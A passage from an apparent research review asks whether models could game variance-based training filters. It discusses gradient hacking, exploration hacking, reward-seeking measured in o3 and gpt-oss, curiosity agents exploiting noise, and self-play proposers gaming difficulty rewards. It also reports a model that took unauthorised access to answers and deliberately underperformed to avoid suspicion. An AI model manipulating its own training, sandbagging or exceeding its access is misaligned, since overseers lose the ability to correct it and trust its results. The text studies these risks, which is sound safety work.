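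A simulated news recommender gave a more realistic example. It predicted which articles people would click, and each recommendation changed both the readers' interests and which kinds of reader stayed. Population-based training made the predictions more accurate, but it also made the readers change faster. It increased these changes only among recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, and reduced them among weaker ones. Recommendations always changed the readers by design, so the simulation can show that selection strengthens the effect, but not how common the effect is elsewhere.

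The same mechanism could apply to a variance filter, although none of these experiments involved reward variance or a language model. Suppose a team trains many models and drops those whose reward variance collapses, as RAGEN-2's automatic stopping rule does. A model that happened to develop a behaviour that raised its reward variance would be more likely to survive, even if it had no information about the rule. Population-based training would then copy that model's parameters, giving the behaviour many chances to spread. A team that picks the best of five finished runs applies far less selection pressure, and can only favour behaviours that one of the five developed by chance. If it picks by a reference score, such as accuracy on held-out tasks, inflated variance makes a run more likely to be picked only if it also raises that score.

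Krueger and colleagues also tested context swapping as a remedy. It moves learners between copies of the environment, so that each learner's effect on future data benefits a different learner. This reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly its ordinary level in most versions of the two simple problems, but it did not work well in the recommender. The equivalent for a variance filter would be to choose one model's tasks by another model's variance. A model would then gain nothing by inflating its own variance, but the filter would be less accurate, since the two models may find different tasks difficult.

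### What deliberate inflation would require

The published warning in RAGEN-2 concerns a capable model that games the filter, which suggests something more deliberate than a lucky habit. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration Hacking*, set out what a model would need in order to influence its own training by changing what it tries. It must be aware of the training, tend to reason strategically about it, be able to form a workable plan, act on that plan, and keep doing so while the updates change it. Applied to variance inflation, these become requirements about knowledge, motive and ability:

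- **Knowledge.** The model would have to know that it is in training and that the system selects prompts by reward variance. It would also need a rough idea of how often it succeeds on the current task, since failing more often raises the variance only if the pass rate is above one half.
- **Motive.** It would have to care about what later training does to it. A model that wanted only a high reward on the current task would have no reason to give any up.
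- **Ability.** It would have to vary its results from one rollout to the next, and continue after thousands of updates that reward success.

A model can vary its results without coordinating its rollouts. If each rollout in a group of 16 independently succeeded with a probability of one half, the chance that all the results agree would be about 1 in 33,000, and the average recorded variance would be 0.25. Coordinating to produce exactly eight successes and eight failures would raise the variance to 0.267, only about 7% higher. Training systems already sample responses at random, which provides some of the randomness needed.

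It is harder to explain why a model would do this. In both the coordinated and uncoordinated cases, a model that could solve the task every time would lose half its reward by failing half the time. It would also expose the behaviour to correction, because the filter would include that prompt in the update, which rewards successes and penalises failures. This correction tends to be strongest at pass rates near one half. As a simple illustration, if a single parameter controls the pass rate p through a logistic (S-shaped) curve, the curve's slope is p(1−p), so the push towards success is nearly three times as strong at a pass rate of 0.5 as at 0.9.

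Deliberate failure should therefore disappear quickly unless something protects it. Variance from luck would last longer, because the expected task gradient does not reduce it. If inflation persisted over a long run, it would more likely come from tasks or actions with random outcomes than from a model that repeatedly chose to fail.

### Could the behaviour survive training?

Researchers have long debated whether a model could protect itself from training updates. *Gradient hacking* (Hubinger, 2019) describes a model that has developed its own goal, hides it, and acts so that training changes the model in ways that favor that goal. In the main example, the model checks whether its goal is still the same and fails badly if it isn't. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the parameters, estimates the effect of changing each parameter while the others stay fixed. Any change to the goal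 would trigger the failure and so appear to worsen performance. Training would then leave the goal alone, and the model would never actually have to fail.

A commenter on the post objected that the check must allow some change in the goal before it triggers. The gradient keeps changing the goal until then, and because real updates have a finite size, one will eventually cross the threshold. The model then starts failing, and training favors removing the check. Another commenter had tried something similar by training an image classifier to misread one handwritten digit as another, in a way that would make examples of those digits produce almost no gradient. Further training on correct labels still fixed the error, although the commenter hadn't tried very hard to prevent this.

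Conjecture's *Gradient hacking is extremely difficult* (2023) argues more generally against the idea. Gradient descent adjusts every parameter at once, including the ones that carry out the manipulation. If part of a network makes the output worse, training weakens that part, its inputs, its outputs and the influence of everything it affects. A model also cannot trade worse performance now for better performance later, because each update depends only on the present loss, the measure of error that training reduces. The author had tried and failed to build even a toy gradient hacker by hand. EleutherAI's *Obstacles to Gradient Hacking* summarises a group attempt that also found no good examples but did not prove that they are impossible.

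More evidence comes from research on tamper resistance, in which developers try to make a model's safety training hard to remove. *Can models gradient hack SFT elicitation?* points out that these developers control the whole training process, while a model can influence only its own internal activity and outputs. Yet several hundred steps of further training consistently undo one of the main tamper-resistance methods. If developers with that much control can't make a model resist training, a model of roughly human ability probably can't make itself resist. The post limits this conclusion to supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers that someone else has chosen.

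In supervised training on a fixed dataset, nothing the model writes affects what it will see next. Conjecture accepts that reinforcement learning and adaptive data sampling are different, because a model's outputs can steer its future data, which gives it another way to influence its own training. A variance filter is a form of adaptive sampling, so the same applies to it. A model that inflated its variance would only have to affect which prompts contribute a gradient, without corrupting the gradient on any of them.

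The arguments against gradient hacking still apply to prompts that get into the batch. If a model gets a prompt selected by failing half the time, gradient descent will act on whatever caused the failures. The arguments are weaker for prompts that the filter leaves out. A model could influence the direction of training by getting prompts excluded, and those prompts would provide no gradient to correct it. The most relevant experimental evidence is on suppressed exploration, which tends to lower reward variance. Jang and colleagues found that language models can, in some settings, resist reinforcement learning by limiting what they try.

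### Do models act on beliefs about their training?

Deliberate inflation would require, among other things, that a model's beliefs about its training affect what it does, and researchers have begun to measure whether they do. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and adapts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. Ordinary tests can't detect reward-seeking when the grader rewards what the developers want, because a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one then behave alike.

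The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing the model's beliefs. They made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy learned that the grader prefers one style of code while users prefer another, and the other copy learned the reverse. The documents covered only what each party prefers and did not describe how AI models behave, so that the model couldn't simply imitate them. The measure is the difference between the two copies:

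rate of a behaviour when the grader favours it and users oppose it − rate of the same behaviour when users favour it and the grader opposes it.

A large positive difference means that the model follows the grader. The comparison must set the grader against another party, because a model told only what the grader prefers might reasonably assume that users prefer it too. The team also used the company's leadership and a fictional European law in place of users. They tested the method on three models trained to please the grader, users or leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified which party each model favoured.

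They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. In one test, the model had promised a supervisor it would be honest but could finish its task only by breaking the promise. A version from late in training broke it 87% of the time when the documents had said the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% when they had said it rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. On average across 14 coding evaluations, the tendency to follow the grader also rose during training, though the trend varied between evaluations. Comparisons between parties other than the grader changed much less.

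Højmark and colleagues also compared OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b with a version that others had trained to cheat on tests. The average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points in the original model and 86 in the version trained to cheat. They suggest that learning to cheat may make a model more reward-seeking in general. If so, it is somewhat more plausible that a network rewarded for producing variance as a proposer could also produce it as a solver, although the experiment involved no self-play.

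These results show that some models can apply what they have learned about their training without being reminded of it. An agent would need this ability to inflate its variance. But the models in the experiment adapted to what they thought would earn reward, and under a variance filter with rewards of 0 and 1, failing deliberately loses reward. A model that cares only about reward should therefore try to succeed, unless it mistakenly believes that developers reward variance itself. Inflation makes more sense for what Højmark and colleagues call an instrumental reward-seeker, which seeks the grader's approval to protect some other goal, such as avoiding modification. Their measure doesn't distinguish such a model from one that values reward for its own sake. They suggest that their method could measure other tendencies, so researchers could use it to instil opposite beliefs about how a training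 system selects its data and see whether pass rates change.

There is no known case of a model inflating its reward variance to pass a filter, but something close to one element of this has occurred. Højmark and colleagues cite an incident from Anthropic's documentation of its Claude Mythos model, in which a model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and then submitted a deliberately worse solution, reasoning that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". There is no indication that it was trying to affect which data it would train on.

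## Which earlier reinforcement learning agents exploited the signal that steered their learning?

Agents much simpler than language models have driven up the statistics that steered their learning. The clearest cases involve curiosity rewards, which give an agent a bonus for reaching situations it can't predict. Other cases involve programs that build or select an agent's training levels.

### Prediction error as a reward

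In many tasks, reward is rare. An agent rewarded only for reaching a distant goal in a maze may never get there by chance, and so never learn anything. A curiosity reward gives it a reason to explore before it reaches the goal.

*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) tested a common version of this reward in 54 games and simulations. A second network learns to predict what the agent will see next from what it sees now and the action it takes. The agent's reward at each step is the squared error of that prediction. The network usually predicts a compressed summary of the image, which works better than predicting every pixel. Its error in a place falls as it trains on what the agent sees there, so the agent earns more reward by going somewhere new.

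This worked well in ordinary games. One version, trained without the game score, outscored a randomly acting agent in 75% of the 48 Atari games. It also learned to avoid dying, because death sent it back to the start of the game, where the predictor was already accurate.

The method assumes that prediction errors come from ignorance, but they can also come from chance. If an outcome is random, the best possible prediction is its average, and the expected squared error is

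(prediction − average outcome)² + variance of the outcome.

Learning reduces only the first term. Suppose the error in an ordinary room starts at 1 and halves with every visit. The total reward from that room can never exceed 2, however often the agent returns. A source of randomness with an error of 0.1 per viewing gives a total of 2 after 20 viewings, and every further viewing adds another 0.1. If the agent can trigger the randomness with an action, it doesn't have to travel to find it.

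### The noisy television

Burda and colleagues did not see this problem in their games, so they built a 3D maze to produce it. The maze had nine rooms, and the agent started in the one furthest from the goal. The agent got a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise. Without a curiosity bonus, it did not find the goal in any trial, but with one it typically learned to reach the goal every time.

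They then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that changed the channel at random. This drastically slowed learning with both versions of curiosity they tested, though some agents learned to reach the goal consistently after enough training.

Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues (2018), in *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability*, found similar behaviour without designing the environment to provoke it. They trained agents in randomly generated mazes in DMLab, a 3D simulator whose standard actions include firing a weapon. An agent given a bonus for prediction errors learned to keep firing until it ran out of ammunition, because each shot changed the image in a way that was hard to predict.

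To measure the effect on exploration, the researchers removed the goal and scored each agent by how much of the maze it covered. The table shows average scores over 30 runs.

| Bonus during training | Area score | Area score with firing disabled |
|---|---|---|
| None | 191 | 217 |
| Prediction error | 72 | 87 |
| Novelty compared with a memory of the episode | 475 | 492 |
| Area covered, using the agent's true position | 796 | 795 |

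The prediction-error agent covered less than half as much ground as an agent with no reward. Its coverage rose early in training and then fell. Disabling the weapon, a source of unpredictable images, made little difference. Savinov and colleagues suspect from videos that the agent then stayed close to walls with varied textures, where a small movement changes the view the most.

In the first experiment, the agent chose to trigger randomness that the environment supplied. In the second, the agent produced most of the surprising images itself, using ordinary actions. Neither agent needed to understand its reward to exploit it. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) describes watching the television as a reward-hacking policy.

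### Attempts to fix curiosity

This problem is older than the television experiment. According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), it appeared soon after Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed prediction error as a reward in 1991. The first solution was to reward learning progress, the amount by which the error falls. If eₙ is the error after n visits, the reward for visit n is eₙ₋₁ − eₙ. Over N visits, these rewards add up to e₀ − e_N, which can't exceed the initial error. Random images give no reward on average, because the error on them doesn't fall.

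*Curiosity-Critic* (2026) compares the two rewards on a grid of 900 cells. Half the cells are predictable, and the other half show 200 new random bits on every visit. The best guess for a random bit is one half, which is always wrong by 0.5, so the error on the random cells cannot fall below √200 × 0.5, or about 7.07. After 35,000 steps with Schmidhuber's original reward, the error on the predictable cells was still 7.11, about the same as the minimum for the random cells. With his later reward for progress, the error on the predictable cells was 2.94.

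An agent can still exploit a reward for progress. The total is limited only if the agent loses reward whenever the error rises. If the software replaces negative rewards with zero, random ups and downs in the error give a positive reward on average. The predictor might also forget a room while the agent is elsewhere, and the agent could then earn reward for the same learning twice. Endless new things to memorise would also provide endless progress. *BAMDP Shaping* describes a bonus with a similar limitation. A television that switches between a few preset images doesn't affect the bonus, but one that keeps showing new images could trap the agent in front of it for ever.

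*How to Stay Curious* proposes another approach, which is to estimate how much of the error is irreducible and leave that part out of the reward. However, an agent would still gain by finding noise that the estimate understates.

Other researchers change what the predictor has to predict. One method uses only features that the agent's actions can affect, which should filter out background noise such as moving leaves. It may not filter out a television that the agent controls, and one of the two versions that slowed down in Burda and colleagues' maze used these features. *Latent World Models For Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (2020) instead trains the features to be similar for successive images. Random images then blur into an average that is easy to predict, though the training might also blur rapid changes that matter.

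Instead of using prediction, Savinov and colleagues' agent remembers what it has seen during the episode and gets a bonus only for observations that would take more than a few steps to reach from anything in its memory. A network trained on sequences of the agent's observations estimates the distance between two images. Changing the channel or firing a shot takes a single step, so it should earn nothing. Google Research's *Curiosity and Procrastination in Reinforcement Learning* adds that after enough channel changes, every show will be in memory, so the television will stop earning the agent a bonus. That argument holds only if the number of shows is limited. With endless new images, the method would depend on the network correctly classifying an image it had never seen as only one step away.

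*Beyond Surprise* (2023) tested a harder version in which the agent carries the television and can watch it at any time. The paper adds a memory of past surprises to an existing curiosity method, so that familiar kinds of surprise produce smaller bonuses. The agent then watched less television, and this was the only curiosity method tested that beat an agent with no bonus, by 0.9 to 0.85. The television still produced the highest bonuses of all the situations the paper measured. The methods that did not beat the agent with no bonus included one that rewarded disagreement among several predictors. In theory, that method should ignore noise, because predictors trained on the same random images should all settle on the same average.

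### Teachers that build levels

Developers can also leave the agent's reward alone and change what it trains on. In unsupervised environment design, a program called the teacher builds or selects levels, such as mazes or racetracks, to suit the agent's current ability. If the teacher's aim is simply to make the agent fail, it often produces levels that no agent could solve. Many systems therefore use regret:

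regret = best achievable return − the agent's return,

where the return is the total reward from one attempt, often with later rewards counted slightly less. If the best achievable return on a maze is 1 and the agent averages 0.4, its regret is 0.6. In an impossible maze, the best achievable return is 0, so the regret is 0 as well. The difficulty is that calculating regret requires an optimal agent for every level. Except in simple environments, developers don't have one and have to estimate regret instead.

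PAIRED, a 2020 system, estimates regret by training two agents, a protagonist and an antagonist, and subtracting the protagonist's return from the antagonist's. The teacher earns reward for building levels that make this difference large. The antagonist's average return can't exceed the best achievable average, so on average the estimate doesn't overstate the protagonist's regret. But a level with a large difference may still be of little use for training.

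In PAIRED, a teacher designs levels and is rewarded for the difference in performance between two students, the protagonist and the antagonist. Jiang (2023), in *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds*, reports that in a car-racing game the teacher often "overexploits the difference in the students" and builds simple tracks that happen to favour the antagonist. The tracks became complex again when the system also replayed levels from earlier in training.

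### Teachers that select levels

Prioritized Level Replay (PLR) is closer to a variance filter. It runs the agent on randomly generated levels, scores each level and stores the high-scoring ones in a buffer. The agent then trains on levels from the buffer, and PLR favors those with high scores and those the agent hasn't seen recently. Neither the agent nor the level generator is rewarded for the scores.

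PLR commonly uses one of two estimates of regret. Both depend on the agent's value function, which predicts the return the agent will get from its current position. Maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC) is the highest return the agent has had on the level minus the predicted return, averaged over the steps of an attempt. Positive value loss (PVL) is the average amount by which results exceed the prediction, with any shortfall counted as zero.

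Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, checked whether these estimates identify useful levels in JaxNav, where a simulated robot must reach a goal using laser distance readings, without seeing a map. They collected 2,500 levels, spread evenly from those the best PLR-trained agent never solved to those it always solved. They compared each level's scores with the agent's success rate p on that level and with the level's learnability, p(1−p).

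MaxMC did not correlate with learnability and correlated slightly with success rate. PVL correlated weakly with learnability, but its scores varied so much that many solved levels ranked alongside the most learnable ones. The agent could already solve most of the levels in the buffers that PLR built during training. The paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that the estimates correlate with success rate instead of regret.

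Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the cause is a poor value function, because an agent that sees so little of the maze can't predict its return accurately. To see how this could happen in a simplified case, suppose the undiscounted return is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the agent can't tell levels apart, so it always predicts 0.7. The average PVL of a level is then p × (1 − 0.7), where p is the agent's success rate on that level. MaxMC is 1 − 0.7 for any level the agent has ever solved.

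| Level | Regret | Learnability | PVL | MaxMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always solved | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.3 |
| Solved half the time | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.3 |
| Solved one time in ten | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.3 |
| Solvable but never solved | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.7 |

PVL ranks the levels in the reverse order of their regret, and MaxMC only separates levels the agent has solved from those it hasn't. PVL would do much better if the agent's predictions were accurate. If the agent predicted p for each level, the average PVL would be p(1−p), the same as learnability.

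Even then, luck could inflate both estimates, as it does reward variance. On a level decided by a coin toss, an accurate agent would predict 0.5, giving a PVL of 0.25 and a MaxMC of 0.5, although the true regret would be zero.

Rutherford and colleagues tested whether regret itself was at fault by training another agent only on levels known to be solvable and scoring those levels by 1 − p, which is close to true regret. This worked about as well as selecting levels by learnability. The same score performed badly when they allowed unsolvable levels, because those levels get the maximum score of 1.

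Their own method, Sampling For Learnability, ranks thousands of random levels by learnability, much as Foster and colleagues later did with questions for language models. In single-agent JaxNav, it did about as well as the other methods on average, but better when each method was tested on the levels where it did worst. They limit it to deterministic environments where the only outcomes are success and failure.

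### Choosing a score

*An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Monette, Letcher and colleagues, 2025) treats level selection as a game between a teacher and an agent. The teacher assigns a probability to each level in a buffer and shifts probability towards high-scoring levels. The agent trains on levels drawn with those probabilities. The teacher also gets a bonus for spreading probability across levels, so that it doesn't settle on a single one.

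They prove that a version of this process reaches a stable point if the game is zero-sum, meaning the agent loses whatever the teacher gains. Regret meets this condition because the best achievable return is fixed, so an agent can raise its regret by 0.1 only by giving up 0.1 of its return. Learnability doesn't meet it, because an agent that fails most of the time can raise learnability by improving. The proof assumes a fixed set of levels and other conditions that they relax in practice.

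Even with a guarantee of stability, the chosen levels may not be worth training on. Monette and colleagues point out that regret can stay high when the agent can't improve any further. If chance or missing information prevents the agent from averaging more than 0.7 on a level where the best achievable return is 1, its regret will never fall below 0.3. A teacher that selects levels by regret could keep choosing that one long after the agent has learned all it can.

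Monette and colleagues also tried to extend learnability to graded rewards by using the standard deviation of the agent's returns. In several environments, this was high on levels where the agent did very badly, so they multiply it by a bell-shaped curve centred on the average return across the buffer. A level whose average return is two standard deviations from the centre gets about 14% of the score it would get at the centre. A level with an average near the centre keeps nearly all of its score, even if its high variance comes from luck. They acknowledge that the score could favour levels with a wide range of outcomes but say they did not find this to be a problem in practice. Like Rutherford and colleagues, they restrict the method to deterministic environments.

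No single score worked best everywhere. In Minigrid, a set of simple mazes where true regret can be calculated, selecting by regret produced by far the most robust agents. In XLand-Minigrid, which has more varied rules and goals, the paper's method beat earlier ones only when it used learnability as the score. On Craftax, a more complex survival game, the version for graded rewards did better than PLR with MaxMC.

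### Filtering without a reward

In the curiosity experiments and in PAIRED, the system that raised the statistic was rewarded for doing so. These cases confirm that even small networks with no knowledge of their training will exploit a statistic they are rewarded for. They don't show that an agent would do the same when a filter only uses the statistic to choose its training data.

PLR filters levels without a reward, and its scores were often misleading. But Rutherford and colleagues trace this to inaccurate predictions, and nothing in their results suggests that the agent behaved in a way that kept certain levels in the buffer. Ordinary training also counteracts such behaviour by making the value function more accurate, which removes the errors that raise the scores of solved levels.

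This is only weak evidence that filtering is safe. The researchers were not looking for gaming, and the robot had no information about the buffer, whereas a language model might know how developers select its training data. Published examples of gaming also can't show how common it is. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) included several in *AI Finds A Way*, but they chose its 26 accounts of AI behaviour for being surprising.

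The firing agent also suggests that variance filters could be vulnerable to randomness that no one added to mislead the agent. DMLab's standard actions already included a source of unpredictable images. A language model's tools may also include actions with random results, such as a search that returns different pages each time, and these could raise its reward variance just as slippery ice can in FrozenLake.

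## What happened when language models were rewarded for writing difficult tasks?

Many self-play systems reward the proposer for writing tasks that the solver finds difficult. This reward depends on much the same statistic that a variance filter uses, so self-play is the closest thing to variance inflation that researchers have observed. In several experiments, proposers learned to write tasks that earned high rewards but taught the solver little.

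### How a proposer earns its reward

In each round of self-play, the solver attempts a proposed task several times, and a verifier, such as a program that runs code or checks a proof, marks each attempt right or wrong. The training system updates the solver using these marks and updates the proposer using a score based on the solver's pass rate, p.

Absolute Zero (2025) applies this to short Python programs, using one network as both proposer and solver. The solver may have to predict a program's output, find an input that gives a certain output, or write a program that matches a set of examples. R-Zero (2025) applies self-play to mathematics questions. *CompassPlay* (2026) gives Absolute Zero's proposer reward as 1 − p, where p is the solver's success rate, for tasks solved in some but not all attempts. Other systems use 1 − 2|p − 1/2|, which is 1 when the solver succeeds half the time and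 falls linearly to 0 when it always fails or always succeeds.

The table compares both rewards with reward variance for a task that the solver attempts eight times.

| Successes in eight attempts | Reward variance | 1 − p, for mixed results only | 1 − 2\|p − 1/2\| |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.875 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
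| 7 | 0.11 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The reward in the last column ranks tasks in exactly the same order as reward variance, because both depend only on how far p is from one half. The 1 − p reward seems to favour tasks that the solver almost never solves, but a task with no successes in eight attempts earns nothing. If p is now the true pass rate, the expected reward is

(1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸,

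which peaks at 0.65 when p is about 0.26. A task with a true pass rate of 1% earns only 0.07 on average. Under either formula, the proposer does best by writing tasks with mixed results.

Neither formula depends on why the results are mixed. If a question leaves the solver to guess among four equally likely answers, the pass rate is 25%, almost exactly where the 1 − p reward is highest. The proposer can also raise the solver's variance without losing any reward of its own, because the solver's failures don't count against it.

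### Theorems full of "or"

In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran self-play for much longer than earlier work had. They aimed to prove as many as possible of 3,323 theorems in Lean, a programming language in which a mathematical proof is a program that the compiler can check. The proposer and solver both started as copies of a 7-billion-parameter model already trained to write Lean proofs.

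In each round, the solver attempts all 3,323 theorems eight times. For every theorem it has never proved, the proposer reads the statement and writes a simpler, related theorem, which the solver also attempts eight times. The basic proposer reward is 1 − p, but proposed theorems earn nothing if the solver never proves them or if they are among the easiest 30% of the round.

The full method, Self-Guided Self-Play, multiplies this reward by a quality score from a third model, called the Guide. The Guide is a copy of the starting model that does not change during the run. It rates a proposed theorem's relevance to the unproved one from 0 to 5, the complexity of its conclusion from 0 to 4, and whether it has unnecessary assumptions as 0 or 1. The score is

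relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − unnecessary assumptions),

with a minimum of zero. A complexity rating of 3 or 4 makes the whole score zero.

The team repeated the run without the Guide. After about four million generated responses, the proposer had begun to write long, convoluted theorems whose conclusions joined many alternatives with "or". Fewer than 10% of the target theorems have such conclusions, but the share among proposed theorems rose to near 100% according to the paper's text, or over 80% according to a figure caption. The average proposed conclusion also grew to almost ten times the length of those in the target set. With the Guide, both the share and the average length stayed close to those of the target set.

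Meanwhile, the solver was getting more theorems it could train on. It trained only on theorems that it proved in one to four of eight attempts, so each had a reward variance of at least 0.11. A variance filter that excluded only theorems whose attempts all succeeded or all failed would have kept them all. But the extra theorems didn't help the solver prove more of the targets.

Bailey and colleagues do not explain why "or" earns so much reward. A plausible reason is that joining many parts with "or" makes a theorem more likely to be provable, since only one part has to be true, while the solver still has to find a part that works. If only one part in four is provable and the solver picks one at random, it will succeed at most a quarter of the time, which is close to the ideal pass rate for the proposer. The solver's mixed results would then come partly from guesswork, even though Lean checks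 each proof exactly.

### How much did the gaming cost?

To compare runs, the team fitted an S-shaped curve to the share of target theorems proved over time and used it to estimate the ceiling each run was approaching. The estimates were 67.1% with the Guide and 65.5% without it, a difference of 1.6 points. When the team refitted the main run's curve to random halves of its data, the estimated ceiling had a standard deviation of 1.1%. If both estimates are equally uncertain and independent, the standard deviation of their difference is about 1.6 points, as large as the difference itself. That calculation leaves out variation between repeated runs.

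The run with the Guide was ahead at every point, which is better evidence that the Guide helped. But it was already ahead before "or" conclusions took over in the other run, so those conclusions can't explain the whole lead. The gaming was extreme in form, but it did little measured harm. Even the run without the Guide proved many more theorems than ordinary reinforcement learning on the target set alone.

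A proposer that never saw the unproved theorems did much worse. It was rewarded only for difficulty and produced many hard but provable theorems, yet the solver ended up no better than it would have been without a proposer. The proposer's reward did not show that its tasks were useless to the solver. Part of the problem may have been that the theorems were irrelevant to the targets, which the proposer had no information about.

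A frozen proposer, which training never changes, can't learn to game its reward. In the team's test, a frozen proposer was better than none but worse than a trained one, even when the trained one had no Guide and partly gamed its reward. The solver soon mastered the kinds of theorem the frozen proposer wrote, and because the proposer couldn't adapt, the number of useful theorems fell.

The solver can also cause useful tasks to run out. When the team trained the solver with CISPO, an algorithm related to GRPO, its responses lost their variety, and it ended up proving each theorem either every time or never. The proposer then received almost no reward and stopped learning.

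### A gate on the training data

In Lean, a false theorem can't be proved and a correct proof stays correct, but other kinds of task may have no dependable answer. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) studied self-play on Python programs, where the proposer writes a program and an input and the solver predicts the output. It examined whether stability depends more on how the system rewards the two roles or on which tasks it allows into training.

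They controlled the second factor with a data gate, a check that a proposed task must pass before the system may train on it. The gate runs each program twice and admits it only if both runs finish and give the same output. With the gate off, the system admits any response in the right format.

The experiments also varied the rewards. A "grounded" solver earns reward for matching the program's actual output. An "intrinsic" solver earns reward when its answers match each other, so if 12 of its 16 answers are the same, each of those 12 earns 12/16. The proposer's reward is 1 minus the solver's accuracy, measured against the program's actual output for a grounded proposer and against the proposer's claimed output for an intrinsic one.

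The team tested seven combinations, using one 4-billion-parameter model in both roles for up to 700 steps. They repeated all seven on a twin task, a small invented language with 15 operators in which every valid program is deterministic and returns a single integer. The table shows accuracy after training.

| Proposer | Solver | Gate | Python task | Twin task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | | 0.14 | 0.53 |
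| Grounded | Grounded | On | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Grounded | Intrinsic | On | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Intrinsic | Intrinsic | On | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Grounded | Grounded | Off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Intrinsic | Grounded | Off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Grounded | Intrinsic | Off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Intrinsic | Intrinsic | Off | 0.007 | 0.18 |

On the Python task, all three runs with the gate learned, including the one in which neither role's reward depended on a program's actual output. All four runs without the gate ended below 1% accuracy, far worse than the untrained model.

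### Two ways to collapse

The twin task shows that the Python runs collapsed for two reasons. Intrinsic solvers, which are rewarded for agreeing with themselves, failed on both tasks. The easiest way to earn that reward is to settle on one answer, whether or not it is right. On the Python task without the gate, the solver's agreement reward exceeded its true accuracy by about 1.0 within roughly 200 steps, meaning its answers were unanimous and almost always wrong. All 16 rewards in a group were then equal, so the solver had nothing more to learn from.

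A grounded proposer would not lose reward from this collapse either. Its reward is 1 minus the solver's accuracy, so it is highest when the solver is always wrong. Both roles could therefore have near-perfect training rewards even though the model had lost the ability to do the task.

Grounded solvers failed only on the Python task. Without the gate, the proposer wrote programs whose output depended on details like the random order in which Python stores some data, or the way it displays decimals. These programs had several possible outputs, and the solver couldn't determine which one had been recorded. On the twin task, where this can't happen, grounded solvers stayed close to their starting accuracy.

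These ambiguous programs have the same effect as the slippery ice in FrozenLake, except that the model being trained supplies the randomness. A proposer rewarded for the solver's mistakes has an incentive to write such programs. But Pu and colleagues did not check whether the reward caused the proposer to write more of them, so the programs may just be what this model produces when nothing filters its output.

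The twin results are less certain than the Python ones because they come from a test of 150 problems, which gives each accuracy a standard error of about four percentage points. The fall to 0.18 is far too large to be chance, but the difference between 0.58 without the gate and 0.60 with it could easily be. The paper also concludes that a strict gate is enough for stability whatever the reward, which is a broad claim given that it tested only three gated combinations and one model.

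### Why did a better-informed proposer speed up the collapse?

With an intrinsic solver and no gate, a grounded proposer led to faster collapse than an intrinsic one. Pu and colleagues call this the Grounded Proposer Paradox, because a proposer scored against real outputs ought to be more reliable. They attribute the faster collapse to the grounded proposer's clean, well-structured programs. These would help a solver rewarded for accuracy, but they make it easier for a solver rewarded for agreement to settle on one answer, so it reaches false agreement sooner.

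This explanation is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that agreement is easiest to reach on ambiguous tasks. The team did not test it separately, for example by giving an intrinsic solver a fixed set of clean programs. The two Python runs also differed in speed rather than final accuracy, which ended near zero in both. On the twin task, the run with the grounded proposer finished with higher accuracy, 0.38 against 0.18. With the gate on, an intrinsic solver learned well from a grounded proposer, so the combination is harmful only when bad tasks can get in.

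### What happens when the gate leaks

The team then made the gate admit a random share of the programs that failed the two-run check, along with every program that passed. They tried seven values for this share, the leak rate, from 0 to 100%. Both roles had intrinsic rewards.

Late in the run, the gap between the solver's agreement reward and its true accuracy on the training tasks was 0.16 with no leakage and 0.44 at 5% leakage. Accuracy on separate validation problems of the same kind hardly changed, from 0.674 to 0.668. It was still 0.651 at 20% leakage but fell to 0.004 at 40%. The reward therefore became a worse measure of accuracy at a much lower leak rate than the one at which the solver could no longer solve the validation problems.

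A broader validation score, averaged over several kinds of problem, concealed the failure. At 40% leakage it was 0.329, slightly above its starting value of 0.313, and it fell below that only at 70%. Comparing it with a clean run would have exposed the problem, since the score reached 0.619 without leakage.

Each percentage is the share of failed programs that the gate lets through, not their share of the training data. If half of all proposed programs fail the check, for example, a 40% leak means that failed programs make up about 29% of what the gate admits. The thresholds would therefore probably differ for a proposer whose programs fail more or less often.

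In another run, the team kept the gate strict for 150 steps and then introduced a 5% leak. Accuracy matched the strict run's until step 400, but by step 500 it was 0.481, compared with 0.686 in the strict run. The team concludes that loosening the gate does harm even after training has stabilised. But the run with a 5% leak from the start did much better, so at least part of the drop may be variation between runs. The team reports no repeat runs to test this.

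Even with a strict gate, the solver eventually stopped improving. In the run without leakage, it improved quickly for about 160 steps while new problems were arriving, then more slowly while it reused old ones. Late in that run, fewer than 1% of the proposer's outputs entered the training pool. Pu and colleagues attribute this shortage to a separate requirement that tasks match the solver's ability. They recommend bringing in tasks from outside instead of loosening the gate.

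### Putting the gate into the reward

As Pu and colleagues describe it, their gate controls what enters the training pool, while the formula for the proposer's reward has no term for validity. Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Self-Play*, include validity in the reward itself:

proposer reward = V × (1 − 2|p − 1/2|),

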